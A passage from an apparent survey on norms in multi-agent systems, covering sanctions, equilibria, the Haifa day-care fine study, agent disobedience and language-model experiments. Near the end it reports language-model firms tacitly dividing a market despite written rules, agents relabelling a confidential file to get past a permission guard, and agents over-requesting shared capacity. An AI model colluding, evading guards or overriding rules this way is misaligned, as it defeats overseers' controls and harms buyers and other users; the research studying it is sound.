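In the only Nash equilibrium in this table, the agent and the enforcer both comply. But the table leaves out some of the enforcer's options, such as punishing the agent whatever it does. If the agent expects this, it gains nothing by obeying, so it may break the norm, and the enforcer does its duty by punishing the violation. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium.

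Game theorists exclude it by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means a player's plan must be the best even in situations that never arise. Punishing an obedient agent would cost the enforcer 1, so a rational enforcer would not carry out that part of its plan. Obedience then depends on the agent knowing the enforcer's payoffs well enough to realise this.

Enforcers also need a motive to do their duty. If another agent rewards them for it, that agent needs a motive too. Grossi and colleagues point out that this chain of norms has no end unless the system regiments or automates enforcement at some level. In Yan and colleagues' example, the rule for removing Bob works only if software removes him or another agent has a reason to do so. Boella and van der Torre instead propose that the enforcers control one another. Grossi and colleagues note that this assumes the enforcers do not cooperate.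 Two corrupt inspectors would defeat it by agreeing never to report each other.

### Obedience as an equilibrium

The gain from breaking a norm often depends on what others do. For example, driving on the wrong side of the road is dangerous if everyone else obeys the rule, but sensible if nobody does. Several researchers therefore treat the choice to obey as a move in a game.

In Boella and van der Torre's *violation games*, an agent plays against the normative system. The agent decides whether to fulfil an obligation by predicting how the system will react, including whether it will sanction a violation. Boella and van der Torre apply these games to trust, fraud and deception. The games explain an agent's decision to obey or disobey, but they do not prove in general that a global property holds in equilibrium. Grossi and colleagues add that the approach has no procedure for turning a norm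 into a system that implements it.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, studied agents that judge each strategy by its worst possible result. This suits an agent whose contract pays only for what it can guarantee to deliver. A social law restricts the strategies of two agents and must leave each a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least *t*. The law is *quasi-stable* if neither agent can guarantee itself a higher payoff by breaking it while the other obeys. It is *stable* if, in addition, all of an agent's legal strategies guarantee it the same payoff.

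A law that leaves each agent only one strategy is a *convention*. Tennenholtz showed that some games have a stable social law but no stable convention. For example, suppose a repair robot and a delivery robot each choose the left or right aisle of a warehouse, or stop in the entrance and block it. The repair robot prefers to be in the same aisle as the delivery robot, while the delivery robot prefers an aisle to itself. Each cell gives the repair robot's payoff first.

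| | Delivery: left | Delivery: right | Delivery: entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repair: left** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Repair: right** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Repair: entrance** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each robot needs a guaranteed payoff of 1. No convention that assigns each robot an aisle is stable. If both are sent to the same aisle, the delivery robot gains by switching, and if they are sent to different aisles, the repair robot does. A law that only forbids stopping in the entrance is easier to sustain because it gives the robots more choice. It is stable, since either aisle guarantees each robot 1 and stopping in the entrance guarantees nothing.

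Tennenholtz also found games with no stable social law, and proved that finding a stable law is computationally intractable in general. His results depend on the agents being cautious. If a cautious agent might be caught, it plans as if it will be, so a sanction of 10 is enough to deter it from a violation that gains it 10, however low the detection rate. At a detection rate of 0.25, deterring an agent that maximises its average payoff would take a sanction of 40. A law that is stable for cautious agents may therefore fail among agents willing to risk being caught.

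In *normative system games*, which Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge introduced in 2007, each agent has a ranked list of goals written in temporal logic and chooses whether to comply with a set of prohibitions, called a normative system. For example, barring the eastbound train from the tunnel prevents crashes. But if that train's first priority is to be able to get through the tunnel, it does better by disobeying, so universal compliance is not an equilibrium. Ågotnes and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has a normative system that makes universal compliance an equilibrium is NP-complete.

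Bulling and Dastani address the global property more directly in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, an approach they later developed in *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016). The designer specifies which behaviour is desirable for each possible combination of the agents' preferences. A set of norms and sanctions *implements* this specification if, for every such combination, every Nash equilibrium produces desirable behaviour. Sanctions work by changing facts that the agents care about. In one example, parking without paying counts as a violation, which leads to a fine of 50 euros.

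In Bulling and Dastani's worked example, two agents each show heads or tails. If they show different sides, two conditions *m*₁ and *m*₂ become true together, which the designer wants to prevent. One agent wants both conditions to hold together at some point, and the other wants *m*₂ to hold at some point. Without norms, the agents show different sides in every equilibrium, so self-interested agents always violate the designer's property. Bulling and Dastani then declare the combination a violation, with the sanction that *m*₁ becomes false. In the revised game, the agents can no longer show different sides, so they show the same side in every equilibrium. The norms secure the property here by regimentation rather than by deterring disobedience.

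Requiring *every* equilibrium to be desirable is stricter than requiring obedience to be one equilibrium among several, and it leaves no bad equilibrium for agents to settle on. But a game may have no equilibrium if players cannot randomise their choices, and the specification then counts as implemented under Bulling and Dastani's definition. A designer should therefore also check that an equilibrium exists.

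Checking whether a given set of norms implements a specification is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether any suitable norms exist is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. Under standard assumptions, both problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Showing that given norms fail requires finding an undesirable outcome and then showing that no agent gains by departing from it. Deciding whether suitable norms exist adds a search over possible norms. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that their sanctions can change almost any fact that matters to an agent, which gives the designer more power than is realistic.

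### A fine that increased lateness

All these models assume that a sanction changes only an agent's payoffs. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested this assumption at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness.

The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came more than 10 minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels per child, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres abolished the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

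The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published data.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fines | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–20, fine abolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after they abolished it. The initial difference in lateness between these centres and those without a fine was not statistically significant, but the increase was. Teachers noticed every violation, since the child was still there. If the global property was that few teachers had to stay late, sanctioning the violations made the system worse.

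A fine that was too small would explain why parents kept coming late, but not why they came late more often than before. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that the fine gave parents information about how a centre would respond to frequent lateness. Before the fine, they may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and abolishing it did not bring back the fear.

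This explanation is consistent with the incentive condition. Suppose parents initially believed that each late arrival carried a 2% risk of exclusion, and would have paid 1,000 shekels to avoid being excluded. Each late arrival then had an expected cost of 20 shekels. A guaranteed fine of 10 shekels that removed the fear of exclusion would have halved that cost.

The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's extra time. At first they may have seen it as a favour they should not abuse. The fine made it a service they could buy as often as they liked. To explain why lateness stayed high after week 16, Gneezy and Rustichini also have to assume that once people begin to see something as a commodity, they continue to do so. They conclude that their data cannot refute either explanation, and expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

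*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), a later replication by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, had a different result. They asked people in online surveys how they would behave in similar situations. Fines reduced the lateness respondents expected of themselves, and the effect disappeared when the fines ended. They found very little evidence that fines had weakened social motives. But people may misjudge how they would behave, and Metcalf and colleagues caution that a survey is not a field experiment. The Haifa study recorded what parents actually did, though only at ten centres in one city and with one small fine.

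A program that knows every possible sanction and maximises its payoff would not come late more often because a fine was added. But the first explanation also applies to selfish, perfectly rational agents that are uncertain about the sanctions, such as software agents that learn about an open system by observing it. If a designer introduces a small fine, these agents may infer that they no longer risk exclusion. The designer can prevent this by announcing that repeated violations will still lead to exclusion, and by carrying out the threat. The second explanation applies only to agents that care about not abusing a favour, which a pure payoff-maximiser does not. Separate experiments are needed to show whether either explanation applies to language models, which learn from human writing.

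## Do the agents remain independent?

The parents in Haifa could still come late after the centres introduced the fine, but they had no say in whether there would be one. Researchers who claim that norms respect the agents' autonomy can therefore mean different things. An agent may keep any of the following:

- *Choice*: the norms leave it more than one permitted action.
- *Ability to disobey*: it can break a norm.
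- *Adoption*: it decides for its own reasons whether to accept a norm as binding.
- *Voice*: it has a say in changing the norms.

A driver whose car has a speed limiter can choose any road but cannot break the speed limit. A soldier given minutely detailed orders can disobey them, even though they permit no alternative. The table compares the main ways to implement a norm.

| | Choice | Ability to disobey | Adoption | Voice |
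|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regimentation** | depends on how much it blocks | no | makes no difference | depends on who may legislate |
| **Sanctions** | depends on what the norms forbid | yes, at a price | yes, under pressure | depends on who may legislate |
| **Norm built in by a programmer** | depends on the norm | no | no | usually none |
| **Norm the agent has taken on itself** | depends on the norm | yes | yes | depends on who may legislate |

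The method of enforcement mainly affects adoption and the agents' ability to disobey. Choice depends on which actions the norms allow, and voice depends on the rules for changing the norms. If a system replaces every barrier with a fine, its agents can disobey, but they may still have only one legal action and no vote on the norms.

The last two rows describe internalised norms. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues argue that agents with built-in social laws are not autonomous, because the laws constrain the agents' design. In their view, an agent gets its autonomy from its *principal*, the person or organisation it represents. A bidding program that cannot break an auction rule may therefore have no independence of its own, although its owner is still independent and could install a different program.

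### How much choice is left?

A *dictatorship constraint* leaves each agent exactly one action in each state. In van der Hoek and colleagues' example of two trains and a tunnel, the constraint β2 is a dictatorship because it forbids either train from ever moving, so each can only idle. Another dictatorship is the law that makes each train move whenever the repaired law allows it to.

In the eight states before a crash, each train must choose between idling and moving, for 16 decisions in all. Each prohibition settles one of them. β1 leaves 13 decisions open, the repaired law with six prohibitions leaves 10, the stricter law that still works if one train disobeys leaves 6, and both dictatorships leave none.

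A train has the most open decisions under β1, but the other train may block it forever, whereas the moving dictatorship guarantees it a passage. This count therefore does not measure how well the trains fare. A designer can easily create a dictatorship by accident, for instance by turning a joint strategy into a law. A designer who wants to leave choices open has to require them in the objective or look for a minimal law.

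The wording of a norm can also leave agents some choice. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, write norms as goals to achieve or avoid rather than as actions. An agent told to keep the corridor clear can then decide how to do it.

### Must an agent be able to disobey?

Many researchers hold that a rule nobody can break is not a norm at all. Their argument runs as follows:

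1. A norm guides an agent's choice between doing what the norm requires and doing something else.
2. An agent that cannot do anything else has no such choice.
3. Perfect regimentation leaves the agent unable to do anything else.
4. A perfectly regimented rule is therefore not a norm for that agent.

The first premise has wide support. According to Balke and her co-authors in the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues, philosophers and deontic logicians mostly agree that agents can violate genuine norms. Noriega and colleagues compare an unbreakable constraint to a physical law such as conservation of energy, which does not guide anyone's decisions.

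The third premise is true of fewer systems than it seems to be. Balke and her colleagues note that a passenger can break a metro barrier and travel without a ticket, so the barrier prevents most violations but not all. Software has similar limits. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. The rule against bad cheques is still a norm, even though the bank has regimented the balance.

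One can also accept all three premises and still call the ticket requirement a norm. Balke and her co-authors distinguish a norm, which exists because people agree on it, from its implementation in the physical world. A fence is one implementation of the ticket requirement. If the fence falls down, the requirement remains, and passengers are once again able to violate it.

A safety engineer may reply that the argument is only about how to use the word "norm". If a collision between two trains in a tunnel would kill passengers, a barrier that prevents it is worth having, whether or not the rule still counts as a norm. This reply succeeds against the argument as stated, since none of the argument's premises implies that breakable rules are safer or better.

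Slavkovik and colleagues give a more practical reason for letting agents disobey. Outside small, controlled environments, designers cannot describe every situation that might arise, so acting responsibly will sometimes mean breaking a norm, as when a guide dog refuses to lead its user in front of a car. They also warn that constraints are easier to impose in digital environments than in physical ones, which tempts institutions to regiment everything they digitise. Doing so can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe.

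The engineer and Slavkovik and colleagues disagree mainly about how often a barrier would stop a justified violation, and at what cost. Suppose a fraction *a* of the violations that would occur under sanctions are justified and prevent a harm of size *B* each, while each of the others causes a harm of size *H*. Blocking them all is better if

(1 − *a*)*H* > *aB*

Let *B* = 1,000 and *H* = 100, and suppose that 1% of violations are justified. Out of every 100 violations, the 99 harmful ones would cause 9,900 units of harm and the justified one would prevent 1,000. Blocking all violations is therefore better, but it would be worse if half of them were justified.

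A middle option is a barrier that stops the trains but that a signaller can open for a rescue locomotive. This moves the ability to disobey from the train to a person.

Very high sanctions raise a similar problem. If the fine for speeding is ruinous, drivers can still speed, but hardly any will. In practice, such a fine differs from a speed limiter only in unusual cases. A taxi driver with a dying passenger, for example, can still break the limit and face the fine.

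### Agents with their own reasons

An agent that is able to disobey still needs some way of deciding whether to do so. López y López and colleagues divide the decision into three processes. In the first, *adoption*, the agent accepts a norm if it meets four conditions:

- The norm is addressed to the agent.
- The agent has not already adopted it.
- An authority that the agent recognises has issued it.
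- The agent has reasons to stay in the society.

An agent has reasons to stay if it can still achieve its important goals, even though its duties get in the way of some others. López y López and colleagues regard this conflict between duties and lesser goals as the sign that the agent adopts the norm autonomously.

An agent that has adopted a norm can still disobey it. In the second process, *deliberation*, the agent picks out the norms that apply in the current situation, checks whether they conflict with its goals, and decides which to obey. Under one possible strategy, called *pressured*, the agent obeys only when punishment threatens its goals.

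| Would obeying hinder the agent's goals? | What would the punishment hinder? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| no | at least one goal | obey |
| no | nothing | disobey |
| yes | more important goals than obeying would | obey |
| yes | goals that are no more important | disobey |

Suppose a hospital forbids delivery robots from using a corridor during visiting hours, and obeying would make one robot miss a deadline whose importance it rates at 5. If the punishment is losing access to the lift, which the robot rates at 8, it obeys. If the punishment is a longer wait for the charger, which it rates at 3, it uses the corridor.

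In the third process, *compliance*, the agent updates its goals. It adds the goals set by the norms it will obey and drops any existing goals they make impossible. It also drops the goals it expects to lose through punishment for rejecting other norms.

The second row of the table shows a problem for global properties. A pressured agent ignores a norm it could obey without losing anything, because it faces no punishment for violating it. In the model, punishment also always follows a violation, so the robot obeys even if the hospital rarely checks the corridor. An agent can therefore decide entirely for its own reasons and still be either more or less obedient than the system needs.

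Slavkovik and colleagues let agents weigh more kinds of reasons, including the public good. Their example is a social media platform that bans explicit images, including those that show breastfeeding or how to check for breast cancer. An activist can obey, post such images discreetly, or post them openly in protest and accept a ban.

Each reason for preferring one option to another has two weights. Its *justifying weight* is how strongly it supports the preferred option, and its *requiring weight* is how strongly it counts against the alternative. Option A is acceptable compared with option B if A's total justifying weight is at least B's total requiring weight, and A is required if its total requiring weight exceeds B's total justifying weight.

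In the example, public health, the prospect of reform and the activist's integrity give open protest a justifying weight of 8 and a requiring weight of 5. The risk of losing the account and the value of general compliance give obedience a justifying weight of 4 and a requiring weight of 3. Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight is at least as great as obedience's requiring weight (8 against 3). It is required because its requiring weight exceeds obedience's justifying weight (5 against 4). The weights are only illustrative, and a small change can alter the result. If obedience had a justifying weight of 5 instead of 4, obeying would be acceptable too.

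### Sorting the disobedient

The activist's post shows an institution only that somebody has broken a norm. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four types of disobedience and argue that the institution should respond according to the type.

| Type | Example | What the agent wants | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct disobedience** | A house robot goes to recharge instead of fetching its owner a third beer, because the owner may be too drunk to notice. | to escape notice or sanction | sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
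| **Norm exception** | A driverless taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency. | to have the sanction waived | waiver, with the violation on record |
| **Civil disobedience** | Activists openly post banned health images. | to change the norm | sanction, and a record of the protest |
| **Trolling** | A driverless car always speeds, to show that its owner can afford the fines. | to be seen and sanctioned | sanction, and exclusion from the reform process |

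The institution handles each case in three stages. First, it determines which norms applied, whether the agent broke any, and whether a valid justification allows the sanction to be waived. It then assigns each remaining violation exactly one type, with unintentional violations as a separate category. Finally, it sends the case to the matching response. The institution records every observed event as a case, and it also records any change of type due to new evidence.

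The design also keeps the norms separate from the *enforcement policy*, which sets the sanctions and defines which arguments the institution accepts. When the institution waives the taxi's fine, it changes neither the speed limit nor the finding that the taxi broke it, so the records stay accurate. The legislator could also use these records to revise the norms, although Slavkovik and colleagues do not propose this. If the institution waives hundreds of fines for the same reason, the legislator should probably write an exception into the norm.

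Only civil disobedience can lead to reform. For a violation to qualify, the agent must declare it publicly, present it as a protest against the rule, show that it is ready to accept the sanction, and explain itself. At a minimum, the explanation must be relevant, fit the agent's account of events, and not contradict reliable evidence. A violation that fails these tests and fits no other type counts as direct disobedience.

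Agents could abuse this route. The classifier treats an agent as a troll only if it gives no reasons, so the speeding car's owner could have it announce that speed limits are too low and that it is willing to pay the fine. Willingness to accept a sanction is weak evidence of sincerity in someone who does not mind the fine. An operator could also run a thousand agents to protest against the same rule and make it look unpopular.

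Two features limit the damage. The protester still receives a sanction, and the protest prompts a review but does not itself change the norm. A review could also count principals instead of accounts. The institution would then need to know whom each agent represents, which Noriega and colleagues consider essential for holding anyone accountable.

The institution could also abuse its power to judge explanations by classifying an unwelcome protest as ordinary disobedience. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes an infallible institution. They leave appeals and whistleblowers, who may need to stay anonymous, to future work. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested the design in a running system.

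### Who may change the norms?

A protest gives an agent some influence, but somebody else decides what to do about it. In the model by López y López and colleagues, *legislators* make that decision. Special *legislation norms* permit them to issue and abolish norms. Legislators may be elected by the other agents or imposed on them. In the systems that Noriega and colleagues describe, agents can make changes while the system runs, but only those that the designers have allowed in advance.

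Voting spreads the power more widely. Balke and her co-authors suggest that an algorithm could observe the agents and, when it finds a pattern, propose a norm for them to vote on. If agents often violate a norm, the system could call a vote on whether to change or retract it.

Voting can also destroy the global property. In the store of 12 units, no user wants the reserve of 4, so all three would vote to abolish the norm that protects it. A designer who needs to keep the reserve must exclude that norm from the vote or give someone a vote on behalf of future users. In this case, giving the present agents more say over the norms makes the property less secure.

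A change to the norms may require a new proof even if it keeps their original purpose. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes *relaxation*, which allows more behaviour than before, from *strengthening*, which allows less. Strengthening, like adding prohibitions to a social law, preserves safety but may remove some of the agents' powers. Relaxation gives the agents more choice but may allow a history that ends in a crash.

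A change also raises the question of what happens to past violations. Balke and her co-authors describe two ways in which the law removes a norm:

- *Annulment* removes the norm as if nobody had ever enacted it, so it loses its effects on past events as well.
- *Abrogation* removes the norm from now on, so it still applies to earlier events.

Suppose a camera records a car breaking a speed limit in March, and the authority removes the limit in June. If the removal is an abrogation, the driver still owes the fine, whereas an annulment means that no violation occurred, so a driver who has paid can expect a refund. A program therefore has to store when each norm was in force, even after the norm is abrogated, so that it can judge old events by the norms of the time.

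The difference also matters to protesters. The activists' accounts may stay closed if the platform abrogates its ban on health images, but annulling the ban removes the reason for closing them. Activists who expect an annulment risk less by accepting a sanction, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that they are sincere.

If 40% of cars exceed a limit of 50 km/h, the fine may be too low or the limit may be unsuitable for the road, and the violation rate alone doesn't show which. A norm that every agent obeys may also be a poor one, since, as Noriega and colleagues observe, the system might work better if agents did something else. To tell these cases apart, the system must compare how well it achieves its objectives when agents obey and when they don't.

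### Revising norms from data

*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz) proposed a supervisor that makes this comparison while the system runs, and revises norms that appear ineffective. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with probabilities that describe how they depend on one another. This first version assumed that the system regimented its norms.

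*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) extended the approach to sanctions. In its example, cars circulate on a two-lane ring road. The city council wants short journey times and few halted cars, and it fines drivers €100 for exceeding 50 km/h. The network learns how likely the council is to achieve both objectives when drivers obey the limit and when they violate it, separately for light and heavy traffic and for a clear and an obstructed road.

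The norm and the objectives have a *positive synergy* if the objectives are more likely to be met when drivers obey, which is a reason to deter violations. If the objectives are more likely to be met when drivers disobey, a higher fine would make success less likely.

The supervisor also uses what it knows about how much drivers would pay to break the norm. Suppose 60% would pay up to 2 units, 30% up to 3, and the other 10% nothing. A sanction of 1 leaves 90% of the drivers with a reason to speed, a sanction of 3 leaves 30%, and a sanction of 4 leaves none. In a traffic simulator, search strategies that used this information and the network settled on a sanction faster than strategies that did not.

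*Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) presents sanctions as a way to control agents without limiting their autonomy. Agents can still disobey, as when a driver speeds, but their autonomy is limited in that they have no say in the sanctions. The supervisor can increase the sanction for speeding until no driver is willing to incur it.

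Knowing what drivers would pay is unrealistic in many open systems. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the agents as black boxes and uses only records of their behaviour. Its norms are prohibitions with a condition and a deadline. For example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

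Each record, or *trace*, describes one vehicle's journey. A separate evaluator labels it positive or negative, depending on whether the journey contributed to the system's objectives. In the experiments, the label depended on the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions and travel time. A good norm forbids negative journeys and allows positive ones, so its accuracy is the share of journeys it sorts correctly.

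Suppose 60 of 100 journeys are positive (harmless) and 40 are negative (harmful). If the 70 km/h limit forbids 10 negative journeys and 5 positive ones, it sorts 55 + 10 = 65 correctly. A 50 km/h limit that forbids 35 negative journeys and 10 positive ones would sort 50 + 35 = 85 correctly, so the method would select it, even though it forbids twice as many harmless journeys. Accuracy counts forbidding a harmless journey and allowing a harmful one as equally bad, so it is a poor measure if the harm is a fatal crash.

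*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) showed that finding a norm that classifies every trace correctly is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest revision of an existing norm that does so. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore aim only to improve the existing norm. Their polynomial-time algorithm generates candidate revisions and selects those that fit the data best. In tests with a traffic simulator, the revised norms were significantly more accurate than the original ones.

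Higher accuracy on recorded journeys does not guarantee better traffic. Those journeys were recorded under the old norm, and drivers may respond to a new limit by taking another road or braking sharply before a camera. The system therefore has to record new journeys after each revision and check again.

The drivers' journeys influence the next norm, but the drivers do not choose what counts as a good journey. In the experiments, neither the vehicles nor the revision algorithm had any information about the objective behind the labels. A driver who thought the council was wrong to put emissions ahead of speed could not express that disagreement by driving differently, and would need a vote or a recorded protest to do so.

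## Do norms produce global properties among language-model agents?

The supervisors that revised traffic norms treated drivers as black boxes, and a designer who sets norms for language models usually has to do the same. A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action. How it decides depends on its training, which the norm designer usually had no part in. The agent receives the norms as sentences in its instructions, and these can be less precise than β1, which listed the exact states in which each train had to wait. An agent told "do not divide the market" has to work out which production plans would break the rule.

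The proofs about social laws covered everything the law allowed agents to do, so they held however the agents made decisions. But they required a complete list of states and actions, and nobody can write one for agents that send emails, edit files and negotiate in ordinary language. Researchers therefore test language models under different rules in small simulated worlds and count how often the desired property holds.

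### Two firms that divide a market

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as the firms' combined output rises. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two firms that sold the same two products over many rounds. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms could not communicate, but each saw past prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept notes from round to round. The setting came from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who found that each firm took over the market for the product it made more cheaply, although nobody had told the agents to collude. The global property in the new experiment was that the firms should not divide the market in this way.

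The researchers measured market division by adding up the squares of the two firms' market shares for each product. The sum is 0.5 if the firms have equal shares and 1 if one firm has the whole market. They also measured how unevenly each firm split its output between the products. They compared both figures with their values at the Nash equilibrium and gave each run a tier, from 0 (neither figure above its equilibrium value) to 4 (severe collusion).

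The experiment had three conditions:

- *No rules*: the firms were told only to maximise long-run profit.
- *Written rule*: a notice also prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that the firms might be monitored.
- *Governance graph*: a public file listed the statuses a firm could have and the permitted moves between them, from active to warned, fined and suspended, with ways back to active.

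Two programs run the governance graph. One checks the market figures against fixed thresholds, and the other applies the penalties. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm produces nothing for a set period. A firm whose figures improve for two rounds earns a credit towards a lower fine. Every round, each firm receives a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to improve its standing. Apart from suspensions, the programs do not interfere with the firms' production decisions. The design relies on the usual condition for deterrence, that the expected penalty should be at least as large as the gain from colluding.

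The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each pair.

| | No rules | Written rule | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tier 0, no evidence of collusion** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Tier 1, mild** | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| **Tier 2, moderate** | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| **Tier 3, strong** | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
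| **Tier 4, severe** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Mean tier** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier for all six pairs. The written rule made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms did worse with it (a mean tier of 3.60) than without it (2.93). The graph made collusion milder but did not eliminate it, since no run in any condition reached tier 0. The threat of penalties was usually not enough, and the programs had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

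The experiment does not show whether the fines or the notices made the difference, because no condition had the notices without fines. The notices contained instructions to diversify across products and updates every round on the firms' progress.

The tier depends on the same kinds of figures that trigger the fines, so a low tier shows that the firms learned to satisfy the monitor, but not that buyers were better off. In the setting reported for the 2024 study, a product's price is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total output, and a unit costs one firm 40 to make and the other 50. At the Nash equilibrium, the cheaper producer makes about 46.7 units and its rival 26.7, which gives a price of 63.3. The agents in that study often settled on a split of about 80 to 5. If they do so for both products, the price falls to 57.5, and each firm earns about 1,438 a round, compared with 1,444 at equilibrium.

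Buyers therefore pay less than at the benchmark and the firms earn slightly less. The split still counts as tier 4 because each firm specialises so heavily. Firms that divide a market can also raise prices by cutting output, and that split would be assigned the same tier. A designer who wants low prices would have to monitor prices as well.

### The case for institutional design

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude from their results that agents can jointly produce a harmful outcome even when each pursues an acceptable goal, such as profit. They argue that designers should secure the global property through the rules, records, permissions and penalties around the agents, which designers can control. Designers cannot reliably control what a model has learned to pursue, and agents may disobey instructions when they benefit from doing so.

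In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), Abdullah X tested which parts of an institution affect how agents behave. An agent at an organisation called Alpha has a confidential file and a task that needs a specialist. It can use a specialist inside Alpha or send the file to a better one at another organisation, Beta. Sending the file to Beta requires approval, and is worth 10 without it and 9 with it. Using the specialist inside Alpha is worth between 2 and 10. Four models each went through 96 scenarios under six sets of rules.

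| Rules | Episodes with a violation, out of 384 | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46 | 332 |
| **Short written rule** | 27 | 349 |
| **Detailed written rule** | 0 | 365 |
| **Detailed rule plus the file's original permission** | 7 | 359 |
| **Guard that checks the file's current permission** | 22 | 358 |
| **Guard that checks the original permission** | 0 | 367 |

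A guard here is a program that blocks forbidden actions. One guard checked the file's current permission. It failed when an agent relabelled the file, which could make the permission look less strict, and then sent it to Beta. All 22 violations happened in scenarios that allowed this, and the model DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them. The other guard ignored the new label and prevented every violation.

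The detailed written rule did equally well, and no agent tried to send the file illegally under it. Under the guard that checked the original permission, agents tried in 51 episodes, and in 44 of these they completed the task legally after the guard stopped them. The guard would still work with a less obedient model, but the written rule might not. Even zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

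A written rule therefore worked for the confidential file but not for the two firms. One likely reason is that the file rule covered a single recognisable act and stated that relabelling did not lift the restriction. Obeying it also meant giving up little, because the approved route was worth almost as much as the forbidden one. The market rule covered a pattern in two firms' output over many rounds, and the same notice told each firm to maximise its own profit. The two experiments also used mostly different models, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. But the results do show that written rules can affect how language models behave.

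Only one agent makes decisions in the file experiment, so it tests compliance with a norm more than a global property. A second experiment by Abdullah X had four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity. If the requests totaled more than 100, the system divided the capacity in proportion to them. In some runs it also capped each request at 30. When the agents' goal was everyone's welfare, agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 16 of 256 decisions if they knew the cap, compared with 2 if they did not. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero.

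In runs without a cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents used the capacity with 99.7% efficiency when each pursued its own principal's payoff. When they were told to maximise total welfare, efficiency fell to 82.5%. Some agents reasoned that the common good justified requesting more than their own task needed, and when several did so at once, they distorted the allocation. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a new experiment. If the hypothesis is confirmed, giving every agent the global property as its goal can make that property less likely to hold.

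### Does the property come from the model or from the rules?

A safe outcome may be due to a well-behaved model or to the software around it, and the way to find out is to change one and keep the other fixed. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, did this with a simulated mining settlement. Its inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it. A central ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world, and either accepts it into the settlement's history or refuses it. The researchers chose five properties in advance:

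- There is only one accepted history.
- The ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a reason.
- Agents can recover their duties from the ledger after losing their memory.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The first experiments kept the ledger fixed and changed the inhabitants, which were originally simple deterministic programs. Removing the filter that decided which observations became lasting beliefs increased the average number of stored beliefs from 817 to 44,021 and cut accepted acts from 16.7 to 5.7 per run. In another experiment, the inhabitants were shut down in the middle of a task and restarted. They were also told about a load of ore that did not exist. The programs that believed this made 5,455 attempts to act on it, all of which the ledger rejected.

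Marsden and colleagues replaced all five inhabitants with agents running on a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 12 runs these agents claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true. When another agent had reserved something they needed, they stopped trying after one to three refusals per run, whereas the original programs tried about 41 times. All five properties held in every run of every experiment.

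Another part of the study, which involved no language model, kept the inhabitants fixed and changed the settlement's rules. Saboteurs weakened the mine at night, and a tribunal had to decide who or what had caused the later collapses. One version of the rules required the records to show what each alarming reading had replaced, so that a sudden change would prompt a closer examination. Without this rule, the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 of 107 sabotage cases. With it, the number fell to 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75.

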